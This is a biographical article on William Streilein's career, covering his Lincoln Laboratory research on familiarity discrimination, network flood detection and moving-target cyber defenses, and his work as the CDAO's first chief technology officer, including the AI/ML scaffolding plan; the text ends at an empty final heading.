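# William Streilein: his career from MIT Lincoln Laboratory to the Pentagon's AI office

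## Education and posts: what the official biographies say

William W. (Bill) Streilein is an American researcher in machine learning and cyber security. He spent more than two decades at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research laboratory in Massachusetts. He then served as the first chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) from 2022 to 2024. Since October 2025 he has been chief technology officer of Noblis, a nonprofit that works for the US federal government.

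Streilein's career is of interest mainly because he had spent most of his working life in a military-funded laboratory, while the Pentagon had been looking to industry for its senior AI people. His predecessor, Nand Mulchandani, had worked in Silicon Valley for more than 25 years, as JAIC (2022) noted when it announced the handover. The CDAO's first head, Craig Martell, came from the ride-hailing company Lyft, where he ran machine learning, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon hires Lyft machine learning expert Craig Martell* (2022).

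### The organizations

MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, and the US Department of Defense provides most of its funding. The laboratory, at Hanscom Air Force Base in Lexington, dates from 1951, when the United States wanted an air defense system. Its first project produced SAGE, the first large computerized command-and-control network. According to the encyclopedia article *MIT Lincoln Laboratory*, the laboratory's work later broadened into radar, space surveillance, satellite communications and solid-state electronics. Its staff design and test prototypes, then pass the technology on, so researchers there work much closer to military users than most academics do.

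The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the Pentagon's AI office from 2018 until 2022. It worked to get AI into use across the department, and its projects included support for the COVID response and for fighting wildfires. In December 2021 the department created the CDAO to bring oversight of data and AI into a single office. The CDAO opened with limited capability in February 2022, SiliconANGLE reported, and it absorbed the JAIC that year. Streilein arrived during this transition, which is how he could be the JAIC's second chief technology officer and the CDAO's first. The transition probably also partly explains why sources disagree about the month he started.

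Noblis, of Reston, Virginia, provides science, technology and strategy services to agencies across the federal government. Like Lincoln Laboratory, it depends largely on government work, but it has no special tie to the military.

### How far to trust the biographies

Nearly all public information about the order of his posts comes from short biographies that his employers and conference hosts published, and most of these are the same text with small edits. The National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade body for defense contractors, published one, *Dr. William W. Streilein*, for a conference in March 2021. It is almost identical to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *William W. Streilein*, except that in one he supports efforts "across the Laboratory" and in the other "across the division".

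The Pentagon's version, CDAO's *Dr. William (Bill) Streilein*, has the same description of his biology work, put into the past tense, and shares whole sentences with the JAIC's announcement of his arrival. A speaker page, MeriTalk's *Dr. William Streilein*, repeats the CDAO text. The copying also left an outdated line in the CDAO biography, which introduces him as the Pentagon office's chief technology officer but ends, "He has been at Lincoln Laboratory since 1998."

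The five pages agree, but they amount to roughly one source, most likely Streilein himself or a press office working from his résumé. This hardly matters for degrees and job titles, which are easy to check and would embarrass everyone involved if they were false. It matters much more for phrases like "recognized leader", which CDAO and JAIC both applied to him in identical words and which therefore don't count as two endorsements. The biographies describe his fields of work but no particular system he built, and the only year they give for his career before the Pentagon is 1998.

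Two research papers help, because their title pages and author notes fix him in a particular place in a particular year. With those added, the sequence looks like this:

| When | Post |
|---|---|
| Nine years, before 1998 | Software engineer at private companies |
| From 1998, dates unpublished | Technical staff, Sensor Exploitation Group, MIT Lincoln Laboratory |
| In post in 2014 | Assistant leader, Cyber Systems and Technology Group, MIT Lincoln Laboratory |
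| Some time between 2014 and March 2021 | Leader, Cyber Analytics and Decision Systems Group, MIT Lincoln Laboratory |
| By March 2021, until early 2022 | Principal staff, Biotechnology and Human Systems Division, MIT Lincoln Laboratory |
| Early 2022 to summer 2024 | Chief technology officer, JAIC and then CDAO |
| Late summer 2024 to 2025 | Principal staff, Biotechnology and Human Systems Division, MIT Lincoln Laboratory |
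| From October 2025 | Chief technology officer, Noblis |
| From June 2026 | Also a member of the Dean's Advisory Board, George Mason University Honors College |

### Degrees and software jobs

Streilein earned a BA in mathematics at Austin College in Sherman, Texas. His master's degree, from the University of Miami, is in music, with a specialty in electronic and computer music. His doctorate is from Boston University, where his field was cognitive and neural systems. All the biographies that cover his education list these three degrees, but none gives a year for any of them or the title of his doctoral thesis.

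The Boston department's research combined brain science and computing. Its researchers developed adaptive resonance theory, a family of neural networks that sort inputs into categories and can learn new categories without losing old ones. Streilein was there by April 1998, the date of a technical report on sonar that he wrote with Gail Carpenter, one of the theory's originators. *ARTMAP-FTR* (Carpenter and Streilein, 1998) mentions uses of these networks that include parts retrieval at Boeing, weather prediction and the analysis of musical scores. Streilein has a music degree, but nothing on record connects it to the work on scores.

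The report also shows that his defense work began before he joined a defense laboratory. The Office of Naval Research helped pay for the research, and the sonar echoes came from a Navy research center. He joined Lincoln Laboratory in the same year, so he seems to have moved there more or less directly. His doctorate may well date from about then too, but that is a guess.

The CDAO and JAIC biographies place Streilein's nine years as a software engineer only in "the private sector". Potomac Officers Club, an events organization for government contractors, published the one biography that names the companies. *William Streilein* lists Brixton Systems, PictureTel Corporation, Wellfleet Communications and the Utah Scientific Advanced Development Center. PictureTel made video-conferencing equipment and Wellfleet made network routers, so at least some of this work was in communications, a reasonable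 background for someone who would later study network traffic for signs of attack. The list doesn't include dates or what he did at any of the four.

If Streilein worked in software for nine unbroken years before 1998, he would have started in 1989 and had no time for a doctorate unless he studied while working. He may have done that, or he may have started earlier and stopped work to study. As he was moving into government, Potomac Officers Club credited him with "more than 30 years" of experience. That figure seems to come from adding his nine years in software to his 23 at Lincoln Laboratory, which makes 32.

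### Lincoln Laboratory, 1998 to 2022

His first known post at the laboratory was on the technical staff of the Sensor Exploitation Group. Only one biography mentions it, an undated speaker's note titled *Future of Cyber Security Enabled by AI* on the website of the Science of Security Virtual Organization (SoS-VO), which serves security researchers. The note describes his research there as using "multisensor fused imagery" in interactive systems for learning and recognition. Fusion combines pictures of one scene from different sensors, such as a low-light camera and an infrared one, into a single image that shows more than either. A person can then train software to find things in the fused image. This was close to his work in Boston on recognizing an object by combining several sonar echoes. His name appears on conference papers about fused imagery from 2000, so he probably took up this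 work soon after he arrived.

At some point he moved from images to computer security. By 2014 he was an assistant leader of the Cyber Systems and Technology Group, according to the author notes in *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014), a paper on a shifting kind of network defense. He managed research and development on "cyber reasoning and response", meaning tools that help defenders understand an attack and decide what to do about it. Kevin Carter, a co-author, was also an assistant leader and led work on models for network security and anomaly detection. Michael Winterrose and Neal Wagner, researchers in the group, simulated attackers and used search methods borrowed from biology to solve security problems. Much of the group's work was therefore modeling, and all the attackers in the paper are simulated.

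According to SoS-VO, he moved directly from the Sensor Exploitation Group to the Cyber Analytics and Decision Systems Group, which he led by the time the note was written. Yet in 2014 he was clearly in the Cyber Systems and Technology Group. The laboratory may have reorganized and turned his part of the older cyber group into the new one, or someone may have updated only the first line of an old biography, which would be typical of these biographies. Either way, the author notes are better evidence for 2014, since they describe a post he held at the time.

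As leader of Cyber Analytics and Decision Systems, he ran entire research programs rather than parts of them. The group applied machine learning to detecting and classifying threats. It also tried to quantify security so that defenders could measure whether a network had become safer, and it worked on moving-target techniques, which keep changing parts of a system so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. SoS-VO also lists work on automatically identifying which computers a given government mission depends on. An agency that does not know this cannot judge how much harm the loss of one server would do.

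The Pentagon's biographies shorten the name to "Cyber Analytics and Decisions Group" and list different interests: passive network and traffic analysis (watching the data that crosses a network without sending out probes), streaming analytics (analyzing data as it arrives) and computer vision. Computer vision is an odd interest for a cyber group and fits his earlier work on images better, so the list probably describes his interests over the years rather than the group's program.

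By March 2021 he had moved again, to the principal staff of the Biotechnology and Human Systems Division. This was the sharpest change of subject in his career, and no reason for it appears in the biographies. The division's fields included bioengineering, bioinformatics (the use of computing on biological data) and biodefense (protection against biological threats). Streilein worked on "concept, strategy, and program development", with an emphasis on applying AI to biosecurity, health and human performance. He seems to have helped decide which projects to take on, whereas in his previous post he had run them. Of his jobs up to then, this was also the closest to his coming work at the Pentagon, where he would advise on uses of AI in a large organization whose main business was not AI.

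NDIA's list of speakers for the 2021 conference included both Streilein and Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who was director of the JAIC when Streilein joined it a year later. No record shows whether the two talked at the event or already knew each other.

He stayed active in the research community throughout these years. He chaired academic workshops on AI for cyber security and on the assurance of robust AI systems, meaning the testing that justifies confidence in them. Potomac Officers Club also credits him with committee work for three meetings, AISec (AI and security), GameSec (game theory in security) and MILCOM (military communications), and with more than 30 papers and chapters as lead or co-author. That is a respectable number for someone who spent much of the period in management, though it gives little indication of how much he contributed to each.

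### After the Pentagon

In August 2024 the CDAO announced that Streilein would return to Lincoln Laboratory at the end of the summer. MeriTalk reported that his two and a half years at the Pentagon had been his only direct work for the federal government, and that his LinkedIn profile still listed him as a principal member of the laboratory's technical staff. The public record doesn't establish why. He may never have updated the profile, but federal agencies do sometimes borrow people from laboratories, and such an arrangement would also explain the stray sentence at the end of his CDAO biography.

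His second spell at the laboratory lasted about a year. He returned to the Biotechnology and Human Systems Division, where he gave strategic guidance on adopting AI "with a focus on biotechnology missions", according to Noblis's announcement of his next job (Noblis, 2025). The trade news site GovConWire described his work more broadly as guidance on AI for defense research, development and operations. The two accounts are compatible, since much of the division's biology is defense work.

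Noblis announced his appointment as chief technology officer on October 8, 2025. He succeeded Chris Barnett, who had become the company's chief experience officer. The post covers more than AI. According to GovConWire's *William Streilein Joins Noblis as CTO*, he manages the organization's technology, patents, laboratories and innovation programs, and oversees internally sponsored research ranging from cyber security and simulation to autonomous systems. Mile Corrigan, the chief executive, cited his experience managing laboratories and his knowledge of AI. On paper, the job looks more like running a small research laboratory than like his advisory work in biotechnology.

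In June 2026 he took a second, smaller role on the Dean's Advisory Board of the Honors College at George Mason University in Virginia, while keeping his post at Noblis. The board helps guide the college as it gives students more contact with research and new technologies, according to George Mason University's *Noblis CTO Bill Streilein Joins George Mason Honors College Advisory Board*. No later move was known as of early December 2026.

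## Research papers: recognizing the unfamiliar and defending networks

Streilein's papers from Boston University deal with a weakness of most classifiers: they assign every input to a class they were trained on. If engineers train a neural network on radar echoes from ten types of aircraft and then show it an eleventh, it will classify the new aircraft as one of the ten. *Threshold Determination for ARTMAP-FD Familiarity Discrimination* (Carpenter, Rubin and Streilein, 1997) described a network that can leave an input unclassified. "FD" stands for familiarity discrimination, the judgment of whether an input belongs to any class in the training data.

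The problem matters for identifying radars from their signals. Military receivers do this with libraries of known transmitters, but new transmitters appear faster than anyone can add them. *Familiarity Discrimination of Radar Pulses*, which Streilein wrote with Granger, Grossberg and one other colleague, reports tests of ARTMAP-FD on this task.

### How the network declines to guess

ARTMAP-FD scales every measurement to lie between 0 and 1, then appends the complement of each one, so an input with two measurements, (a₁, a₂), becomes A = (a₁, a₂, 1−a₁, 1−a₂). During training the network sorts inputs into categories. Each category has a list of weights, w, which records the smallest value so far in each position of A among that category's inputs. The smallest complement corresponds to the largest original value, so the weights give both the bottom and the top of the range for each measurement.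 With two measurements, these ranges form a rectangle that just encloses the category's training points, and with more they form a box in many dimensions, or "hyperbox".

When a new input arrives, the network picks the category that fits it best and computes a familiarity score:

φ(A) = |A∧w| / |w|

Here ∧ takes the smaller of each pair of numbers, and |·| adds up the components. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the network predicts the category's class. Otherwise it makes no prediction.

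Suppose the training points in one category span the rectangle from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.5). The weights are then (0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5), which add up to 1.6. The input (0.3, 0.4) lies inside the rectangle, and its full form is (0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6). No component is smaller than the matching weight, so A∧w equals w and the score is 1. The input (0.9, 0.9) becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Taking the smaller of each pair gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), so the score is 0.7/1.6 = 0.44, and a threshold of 0.9 rejects it. An input just outside the rectangle, such as (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.94 and passes.

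An older formula divided by the number of measurements instead of by |w|. In the example, that would give (0.3, 0.4) a score of 1.6/2, or 0.8, and the network would reject an input from the middle of its own training range. Dividing by |w| gives every input inside the box a score of 1, whatever the box's size. In simulations, Carpenter and colleagues found that the older formula separated familiar from unfamiliar targets less well.

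One way to choose the threshold is to hold back some of the training data, including a few classes that the network never sees, and pick the value that best separates those classes from the familiar ones. The 1997 paper's more original idea was to get the threshold from training. When a training example is correctly matched to a category, the category's score just before learning shows how a familiar input scores. When an example is matched to a category for the wrong class, the network has to reset and search again, and that mistaken match can stand in for an unfamiliar input. This method needs no held-back data, so the network can adjust its threshold while it continues to learn.

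### Results on radar and sonar

For the test on real signals, Granger and colleagues used 800 pulses that a Canadian defense laboratory had collected from 12 ship navigation radars. They trained the network on three quarters of the pulses from nine radars, then tested it on the remaining quarter and every pulse from the other three radars. The hit rate is the share of familiar pulses that the network correctly classified as familiar, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unfamiliar pulses that it wrongly classified as familiar.

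They compared it with a nearest-neighbor method, which stores every training pulse and rejects a new one if it lies too far from the closest stored example. They also extended that method to look at several neighbors.

| Method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Stored vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTMAP-FD | 0.95 | 0.02 | 21 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.94 | 0.13 | 446 |
| 5 nearest neighbors | 0.94 | 0.04 | 446 |
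| 25 nearest neighbors | 0.93 | 0.02 | 446 |

With 25 neighbors, the older nearest-neighbor method did almost as well as ARTMAP-FD, so ARTMAP-FD's main advantages on this data are memory and speed. Each box takes two vectors, so 21 vectors means ten or eleven boxes for nine radars. The pulses from each radar must have formed a fairly compact cluster, which is close to ideal for this kind of network.

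Simulated aircraft were harder. One set had 36 shapes that differed only in the position and length of their wings, and the network trained on half of them. From a single echo it reached a hit rate of 0.77 with a false-alarm rate of 0.24. The best possible threshold would have given nearly the same rates, 0.77 and 0.23, so the problem was that one echo didn't hold enough information to tell such similar shapes apart. After 100 echoes, or five seconds of observation, the rates improved to 0.99 and 0.06. The nearest-neighbor methods did far worse on the simulated aircraft, with hit rates of 0.11 to 0.14, because they rejected nearly everything.

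In 1998 Carpenter and Streilein used a related network to identify six underwater objects from sets of three sonar echoes, and it got 91.6% right. The best earlier result on the same task was 87.0%.

### Detecting probes and floods

Network defenders have a similar problem, since they want to notice traffic that doesn't fit the usual pattern. Attackers often begin by probing a network to find out what machines it contains and what services those machines run. They may then launch a denial-of-service attack, which stops legitimate users from reaching a service. Attackers could easily evade early probe detectors by sending a few carefully made packets over a long period.

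Lincoln Laboratory responded with a real-time detector, described in *Detecting low-profile probes and novel denial-of-service attacks* (2001), that gives each alarm a confidence value. An analyst can set the minimum confidence required. A lower minimum catches more attacks but produces more false alarms, as with the threshold in ARTMAP-FD.

A separate detector dealt only with floods, the attacks that use up a network's capacity. In *Detecting Flood-based DoS Attacks with SNMP/RMON* (2003), Streilein, Fried and Cunningham wanted to find floods without buying new equipment or redesigning the network. They used the packet counts, sorted by packet size, that ordinary switches already keep.

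They collected 52 days of data from one switch in a working network, with a reading every five minutes, and added simulated attacks that took up half of the internet connection. They then compared two detectors. The first, of a kind common in commercial products, used only how busy the connection was. It had a separate average for each of the 288 five-minute periods in a day and raised an alarm when traffic was more than three standard deviations from the average for that period. The second was a small neural network that also used the time of day and the mix of packet sizes.

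The neural network detected 98.6% of the floods with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, while the simple model detected 93.1% with a false-alarm rate of 6.9%. At 288 readings a day, that means about 4 false alarms instead of about 20. The neural network seems to have relied heavily on packet sizes. Floods of small packets stood out because they changed the usual mix of sizes, while floods of large packets looked more like normal traffic and had to be heavier to be detected.

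The team also built a test network and staged two real floods on it. Detection fell to 96.2%, with 3.8% false alarms. Requiring several alerts in a row before raising an alarm cut false alarms to 0.2% but also lowered detection to 90.9%. The test network took a reading every minute, so false alarms dropped from about 55 a day to about 3, and most operators would probably accept the lower detection rate in return.

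These are good results for a method that needs few resources, but a flood that fills half the line is conspicuous, and the slides include the caveat that attackers can change their packet sizes. The data also came from a single network and excluded weekends and holidays. The neural network had one output for normal traffic and one for anomalous traffic, so it was presumably trained on simulated floods as well as normal days. If so, its task was easier than that of ARTMAP-FD, which had to reject radars that were not in its training data.

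### Moving-target techniques

Unlike a detector, which has to recognize an attack, moving-target techniques keep changing the system so that the attack fails whether or not anyone notices it. They are also meant to make computers differ from one another, because an attack that works on one copy of a popular program normally works on millions.

Streilein co-wrote a review of the field (Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues, 2014). An earlier survey by the group had found more than 120 papers on such techniques, but nobody had tried most of the techniques outside a laboratory. The review sorted the techniques into five domains by the part of the system that changes, and matched each domain to the stages of an attack: reconnaissance (finding a target), access (learning its details), development (building the attack), launch, and persistence (keeping a foothold).

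| Domain | What changes | Stages it mainly disrupts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Addresses, ports, routes or protocols | Reconnaissance, launch | Public servers have to stay easy to find |
| Platforms | Operating system, processor or virtual machine | Access, development, persistence | Moving a running program is hard, and each extra platform may have its own flaws |
| Runtime environments | Memory layout or the encoding of instructions | Development, launch | A leak of memory contents can give the layout away |
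| Software | A program's internal code, but not its function | Development, launch | It is hard to be sure that the variants behave alike, and they often run slower |
| Data | The format or encoding of data | Development, launch | Few formats are practical, and each needs extra code |

By 2014, only one technique had really succeeded: address space layout randomization (ASLR), which was standard in all the major desktop operating systems. ASLR puts parts of a program at different places in memory each time the program starts, so an attack that depends on a fixed address usually fails. The reviewers knew of no dynamic data technique in real use.

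Okhravi and colleagues were most critical of dynamic networks. If a network hides its machines from outsiders, it breaks the ordinary arrangement in which users connect to a server, and an encrypted private network would isolate the machines better. If the network stays open, its users can still visit a malicious website, and changing their addresses does nothing to protect them. The researchers concluded that on public networks these techniques required a lot of extra infrastructure and gave little protection.

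Dynamic platforms can even make a program less secure. For example, a program might move among three operating systems, only one of which an attacker can break into. If the attacker needs to keep control for a long time, the moves help the defender by interrupting the attack. If a few seconds of control are enough, the attacker can wait until the program moves to the vulnerable system. The attack would have failed if the program had stayed on one of the other two. The defense therefore helps only when the program moves before the attacker can finish.

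A simulation of attackers by Winterrose and colleagues, from the same year, supports this. The defender had five operating systems: four versions of Linux, and FreeBSD, which shares little code with them. One defense rotated through Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD in a fixed order, to make each system as different as possible from the last. The other chose at random from all five. Attackers had to spend effort building a way into each system and scored only after three successes in a row.

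The fixed rotation worked better in contests of 75 rounds, and random choice worked better in contests of 125. The researchers assumed that an attack on one system took 25 rounds of effort on average, so an attacker needed about 75 rounds to prepare for all three systems in the rotation. The fixed rotation did well in the shorter contests because they ended at about the time the attacker was ready. Whether a real contest counts as short or long therefore depends on how quickly attackers can find flaws, which the simulation can't measure.

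The attackers also learned to put heavy effort into FreeBSD when the rotation was fixed, but mostly ignored it when systems were chosen at random. In the fixed rotation, FreeBSD came up every third round, and nothing they built for Linux was likely to work on it. Attackers are therefore likely to concentrate on an unusual system if defenders add one to a predictable rotation.

### Why these defenses often fall short

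Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues (2014), in *On the Challenges of Effective Movement*, tried to say exactly what a good moving-target defense would need. Streilein was again a co-author. They divided a system into a part that moves, D, and a part that stays still, S, and set three requirements:

- **Coverage:** I(D;S) = 0, and S alone is not enough for an attack. I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another, so the fixed part must reveal nothing about the moving part.
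- **Unpredictability:** H(D) is large. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that grows with the number of equally likely positions.
- **Timeliness:** I(D at time t₀+T; D at time τ) = 0 for every τ up to t₀. Here t₀ is the attacker's last look at the system and T is the time an attack takes. Nothing the attacker saw earlier may still be of use when the attack arrives.

Coverage needs both conditions, because a system in which nothing moves would meet the first and still be completely open to attack. The authors also rejected measuring coverage by the share of the system that moves. If only a tenth of a set of files matter, a defense that protects 80% of the set might miss all the important ones, as might a defense that protects 50%.

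ASLR had trouble with all three requirements. Many Linux programs left their main code at a fixed address, so coverage was incomplete. Unpredictability varied across memory. The heap, where a program stores working data, had 13 bits of randomness, or 8,192 possible positions. Shared libraries had 28 bits, or about 268 million positions, but they stayed at fixed distances from one another, so an attacker who found one could locate the rest. ASLR also shuffled memory only when a program started, so leaked information stayed useful to an attacker until the program closed.

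Hobson and colleagues thought timing was the field's worst problem. Designers often moved things on a timer without asking what the attacker would be doing between moves. Moving faster isn't enough by itself. Shuffling after every guess at most doubles the expected number of guesses for an attacker who guesses at random, but it helps far more against one who learns from each attempt.

The requirements are probably too strict as a test of whether a defense is worth having. The same paper treats coverage as all or nothing, yet says that ASLR made attacks on memory significantly harder. A defense can fail to meet the definition and still slow attackers down a lot. The definitions are more useful for finding the weak point in a design, though the authors admitted that nobody yet had good ways to measure real systems against them.

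In *Moving Target Techniques* (2016), Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer reported that, for 45% of the functions in a main Linux library, a single timing observation could narrow the candidates to ten or fewer. They concluded that systems need to reshuffle periodically while they run. Streilein and four colleagues had published a paper on such reshuffling in 2015. In the 2016 article, the three also advised defenders to check how much a technique would reduce performance, choose it for a specific threat, and combine it with other defenses.

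That cautious view has held up well. ASLR is still standard in the main operating systems, and security engineers generally regard it as one of several layers of protection. Most of the more ambitious techniques never became nearly as common.

### His share of the work, and the workshops

All these papers are joint work, and the order of names is only a limited guide to who did what. The Boston papers list their authors alphabetically, so Streilein's place at the end doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The 2003 flood study is the best evidence of work he did himself, because his name comes first, out of alphabetical order, and his initials are on the slides. He comes last on the three moving-target papers from 2014, which in computing is often the place of a senior colleague or supervisor, and by then he was helping to run the group. He may have shaped the ideas, found the money or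 written whole sections. The papers are good evidence of what his group worked on, but they don't show which ideas were his. All of them predate his move into biotechnology.

He chaired workshops in fields close to these papers, though his biographies don't give the years. AICS, on AI for cyber security, covered the subject of the flood detector. RAISA, on robust AI systems assurance, was closer to his work in Boston, since a classifier that can't detect unfamiliar inputs is hard to rely on outside the laboratory. A workshop chair usually chooses topics and oversees the selection of other people's papers, so the role is better evidence of his standing among researchers than of his own results.

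## Chief technology officer at the Pentagon: appointment, duties and departure

Streilein probably started at the Pentagon in February 2022, as chief technology officer of the JAIC, and kept the title when the CDAO absorbed the JAIC that June. The JAIC announced on March 8 that he had taken over from Nand Mulchandani, but the announcement includes praise for his "making an impact on day one", so he must already have been at work for a while.

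Later accounts disagree about the date, mostly because the CDAO came into being in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 8, 2021 | Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks orders the creation of the CDAO |
| February 1, 2022 | The department sets out the new office's functions, and it opens that month with limited capability |
| March 8, 2022 | The JAIC announces Streilein's appointment |
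| June 1, 2022 | The CDAO reaches full operating capability, having merged four older bodies |
| October 1, 2022 | Target for finishing the transfer of staff and resources |

The four older bodies were the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the Chief Data Officer and Advana, a data analytics program.

Sources disagree on when Streilein started at the CDAO, partly because they date the office itself differently. Burgan, a reporter at MeriTalk, gave his start as February in a 2024 report, and Martell (2024), in *Statement for the Record*, also told Congress that the office began that month. MeriTalk contradicted its earlier report in July 2025 by saying he arrived in the summer, which fits a June start for the office. FedScoop's *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office*, from June 1, 2022, lists him among "new hires", although he had already been doing the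 job at the JAIC for at least about three months. ExecutiveGov's *William Streilein to Step Down* treats the CDAO as the JAIC under a new name, which combines two separate events. Some accounts give May 2022, perhaps as a loose date for the merger, and others give about 2023, which is too late.

Streilein had earlier work to build on, because Mulchandani had held the JAIC post from 2019. This is relevant to the CDAO's later claim that Streilein established its technology office.

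### What the CDAO was for

The JAIC began under the department's chief information officer, with orders to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. Hicks had the CDAO report directly to her instead, and later said she wanted its head to be "empowered", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

Under the February 2022 instructions, the office was to lead strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI, and remove obstacles to their use inside the department. It had to build digital infrastructure that the armed services and defense agencies could use for their own AI. It would also spread a few proven tools and provide digital help during a crisis.

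Most of this amounts to helping other people build AI, because a central office like the CDAO could build only a small fraction of the department's AI projects itself. The Government Accountability Office counted more than 685 under way in early 2021.

### His duties and his colleagues'

The CDAO biography describes his job as providing "strategic awareness, direction and leadership" for data, analytics and AI across the department. That could cover work as different as choosing technical standards and giving talks. No public document specifies which decisions he could make.

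The list of leaders is more useful because it shows who else was in charge of what. Craig Martell headed the office, with Margaret Palmieri as his deputy. Below them, five more deputies ran acquisition, policy, enterprise platforms, digital services and "algorithmic warfare", the directorate for military uses of AI. Streilein came next on the list, along with the chief operating officer, Dan Folliard, and the chief of AI assurance, Jane Pinelis. Diane Staheli had recently taken charge of responsible AI, the division for the department's ethical principles.

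Pinelis and Staheli therefore held the two posts closest to Streilein's earlier interest in whether classifiers are reliable. He still presented their subjects, testing and responsible AI, to industry. *AI/ML Scaffolding and AI Assurance*, his undated set of slides from an industry day after June 2022, treats them as the two parts of assurance and includes "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The slides are good evidence that he understood and promoted this work, but not that he ran it.

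A CDAO organization slide shown at a procurement event lists ten units, five directorates and five offices. Streilein's Chief Technology Office is one of the offices, alongside resource management and the chief of staff. Judging by the slide, it appears to be a central technical staff serving the directorates, which would fit the wording of his biography.

### What "AI/ML scaffolding" meant

The project most closely associated with Streilein is "AI/ML scaffolding" (ML is machine learning), the CDAO's name for shared services that military teams would otherwise have to find or build themselves before they could use AI.

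Suppose a Coast Guard team wants software that spots small boats in camera footage. Under the scheme in Streilein's slides, the CDAO would help the team label its images and remove anything sensitive. Companies and laboratories would then compete to build a model from the data. Testers would check the candidates, and the team would receive the best one, packaged to run on its own systems. Data from real use would go back into the next round of development.

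Much of the help offered was administrative. The slides list access to existing contracts, review of contract language, agreements on data use and decisions about classification, as well as technical services such as catalogs of models and tools for monitoring them. The administrative focus was probably sensible, because a team with good data and a willing supplier may still spend months finding out whether it is allowed to give the supplier the data.

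Streilein also wanted the CDAO to track how far AI had spread. His slides show its use in each area of the department on a scale from "nascent" to "integral". By collecting data at every step, the office could see which areas were behind and direct money to them.

At the time of the industry day, most of this was still a plan. Streilein asked companies for white papers, demonstrations, a cost model and more basic "ideas on scaffolding". In a later presentation, given sometime between August 2023 and February 2024, he listed nearly the same services and was still looking for industry partners.

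Some of it had been built by 2024, when Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, listed in Streilein's slides as the scaffolding lead, described a portfolio of services called Alpha-1. Federal News Network reported that Alpha-1's first service was data labeling and that three programs were using it: the Navy's Project Harbinger, the Marine Corps' Smart Sensor and a Coast Guard project to detect objects at sea. Lugo called labeling a "huge gap" across the department. He said the most advanced programs already had suppliers, but on terms that sometimes kept the government from owning or sharing the data. Programs using Alpha-1 had to make their data available to others and keep their systems compatible.

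Defense Daily's *CDAO Supporting DoD Autonomy Efforts With Autonomy Scaffolding* describes Alpha-1 in similar terms and connects it to Replicator, the department's effort to field cheap drones in large numbers. For autonomous vehicles, however, Lugo's team worked only on perception software, which interprets what a sensor detects. The program offices remained responsible for the software that commands the vehicle.

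Three programs is few compared with 685 projects, though data labeling was only the first service. In February 2024, almost five months into the fiscal year, Congress had still not passed a full defense budget, and Martell told reporters that the CDAO had to "cannibalize some things" to keep others going. The scaffolding was among the work that suffered, according to Defense News (2024).

### Money, staff and the question of a loan

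In his later presentation, *Accelerating AI Adoption for DoD Decision Advantage*, Streilein said his office managed the CDAO's small-business research programs, which were due to spend $23 million in fiscal 2024 on subjects such as scaffolding, command and control, and talent management. These programs are the clearest public example of something his office ran.

The directorate's whole allocation for that year was much larger, more than $340 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*. For comparison, HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, a commercial copy of federal budget data, lists a CDAO request of about $615 million for one of its research budget lines in fiscal 2024.

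The office had $340 million, so it did more than give advice. It is much less clear how much control Streilein had over the money, because a directorate's budget can include funds for programs that other people run. The public accounts don't break the figure down or give the number of staff.

It is also unclear whether he was a federal employee or on loan from Lincoln Laboratory. Potomac Officers Club contrasted his 23 years at the laboratory with his "government service", which suggests that he left one employer for another. His slides also give him a government email address with the label for civilians. But someone on loan could have had the same address and biography. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from federally funded research centers for up to two years, with an extension of up to two more. Streilein stayed two and a half years and had a laboratory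 post before and after, which would be typical of such a loan. Together with the outdated lines in his biography and LinkedIn profile, this makes a loan slightly more likely than not, but it is still a guess.

### The departure and the CDAO's praise

The CDAO announced Streilein's departure on August 19, 2024, without giving a reason. Martell had resigned earlier that year, and Radha Plumb, an expert in defense acquisition, had become head of the office in April, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Nothing published connects her arrival with his departure, though senior staff often change under a new head.

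*CDAO's first tech chief Bill Streilein exits for academia*, a news report by Vincent from the same day, contains the fullest version of the farewell statement. In it, the CDAO's leaders thanked Streilein for "immense technical leadership" and credited him with establishing the Chief Technology Office, shaping the department's thinking on generative AI and scaffolding, and often being "the face of CDAO" in public. MeriTalk and ExecutiveGov took much the same words from the CDAO's LinkedIn post, so their reports do not independently confirm the praise. Employers write such statements to be kind to people who are leaving, so this one is weak evidence on its own.

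The evidence supports the claim about the office reasonably well. The CDAO had a technology office with its own budget and at least one set of programs to manage. The office also remained after he left, since "Chief Technology Officer" still appears on an organization chart dated February 13, 2025 (CDAO, 2025). It is harder to say how much of the office he created and how much he brought over from the JAIC.

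Streilein can fairly be said to have shaped the scaffolding plan, since he explained it to industry in detail and kept promoting it for at least a year or so. But Martell, Lugo or either of two leaders of the algorithmic warfare directorate could have had the idea first. By December 2022, Martell was using the term for the CDAO's entire job. He said the office had first expected to produce modeling tools and now wanted to build "the scaffolding that goes around the model" (Defense News, 2022). Lugo led the project, and the industry-day slides list the two directorate leaders as contacts ahead of both Lugo and Streilein.

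There is less evidence on generative AI. In the later presentation, Streilein asked for a "maturity model" for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The CDAO would use it to determine how capable a language model had to be for a given military task, then see where existing models fell short. The proposal fits the CDAO's claim, but Lugo led Task Force Lima, the department's group on generative AI, and no public document links a particular policy to Streilein.

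He spoke at conferences so often that his role as a public face is hardly in doubt. The statement doesn't mention any system he delivered or decision he made. This may only be because farewells are usually vague, or it may be because his job consisted largely of planning and persuasion.

### What became of the post

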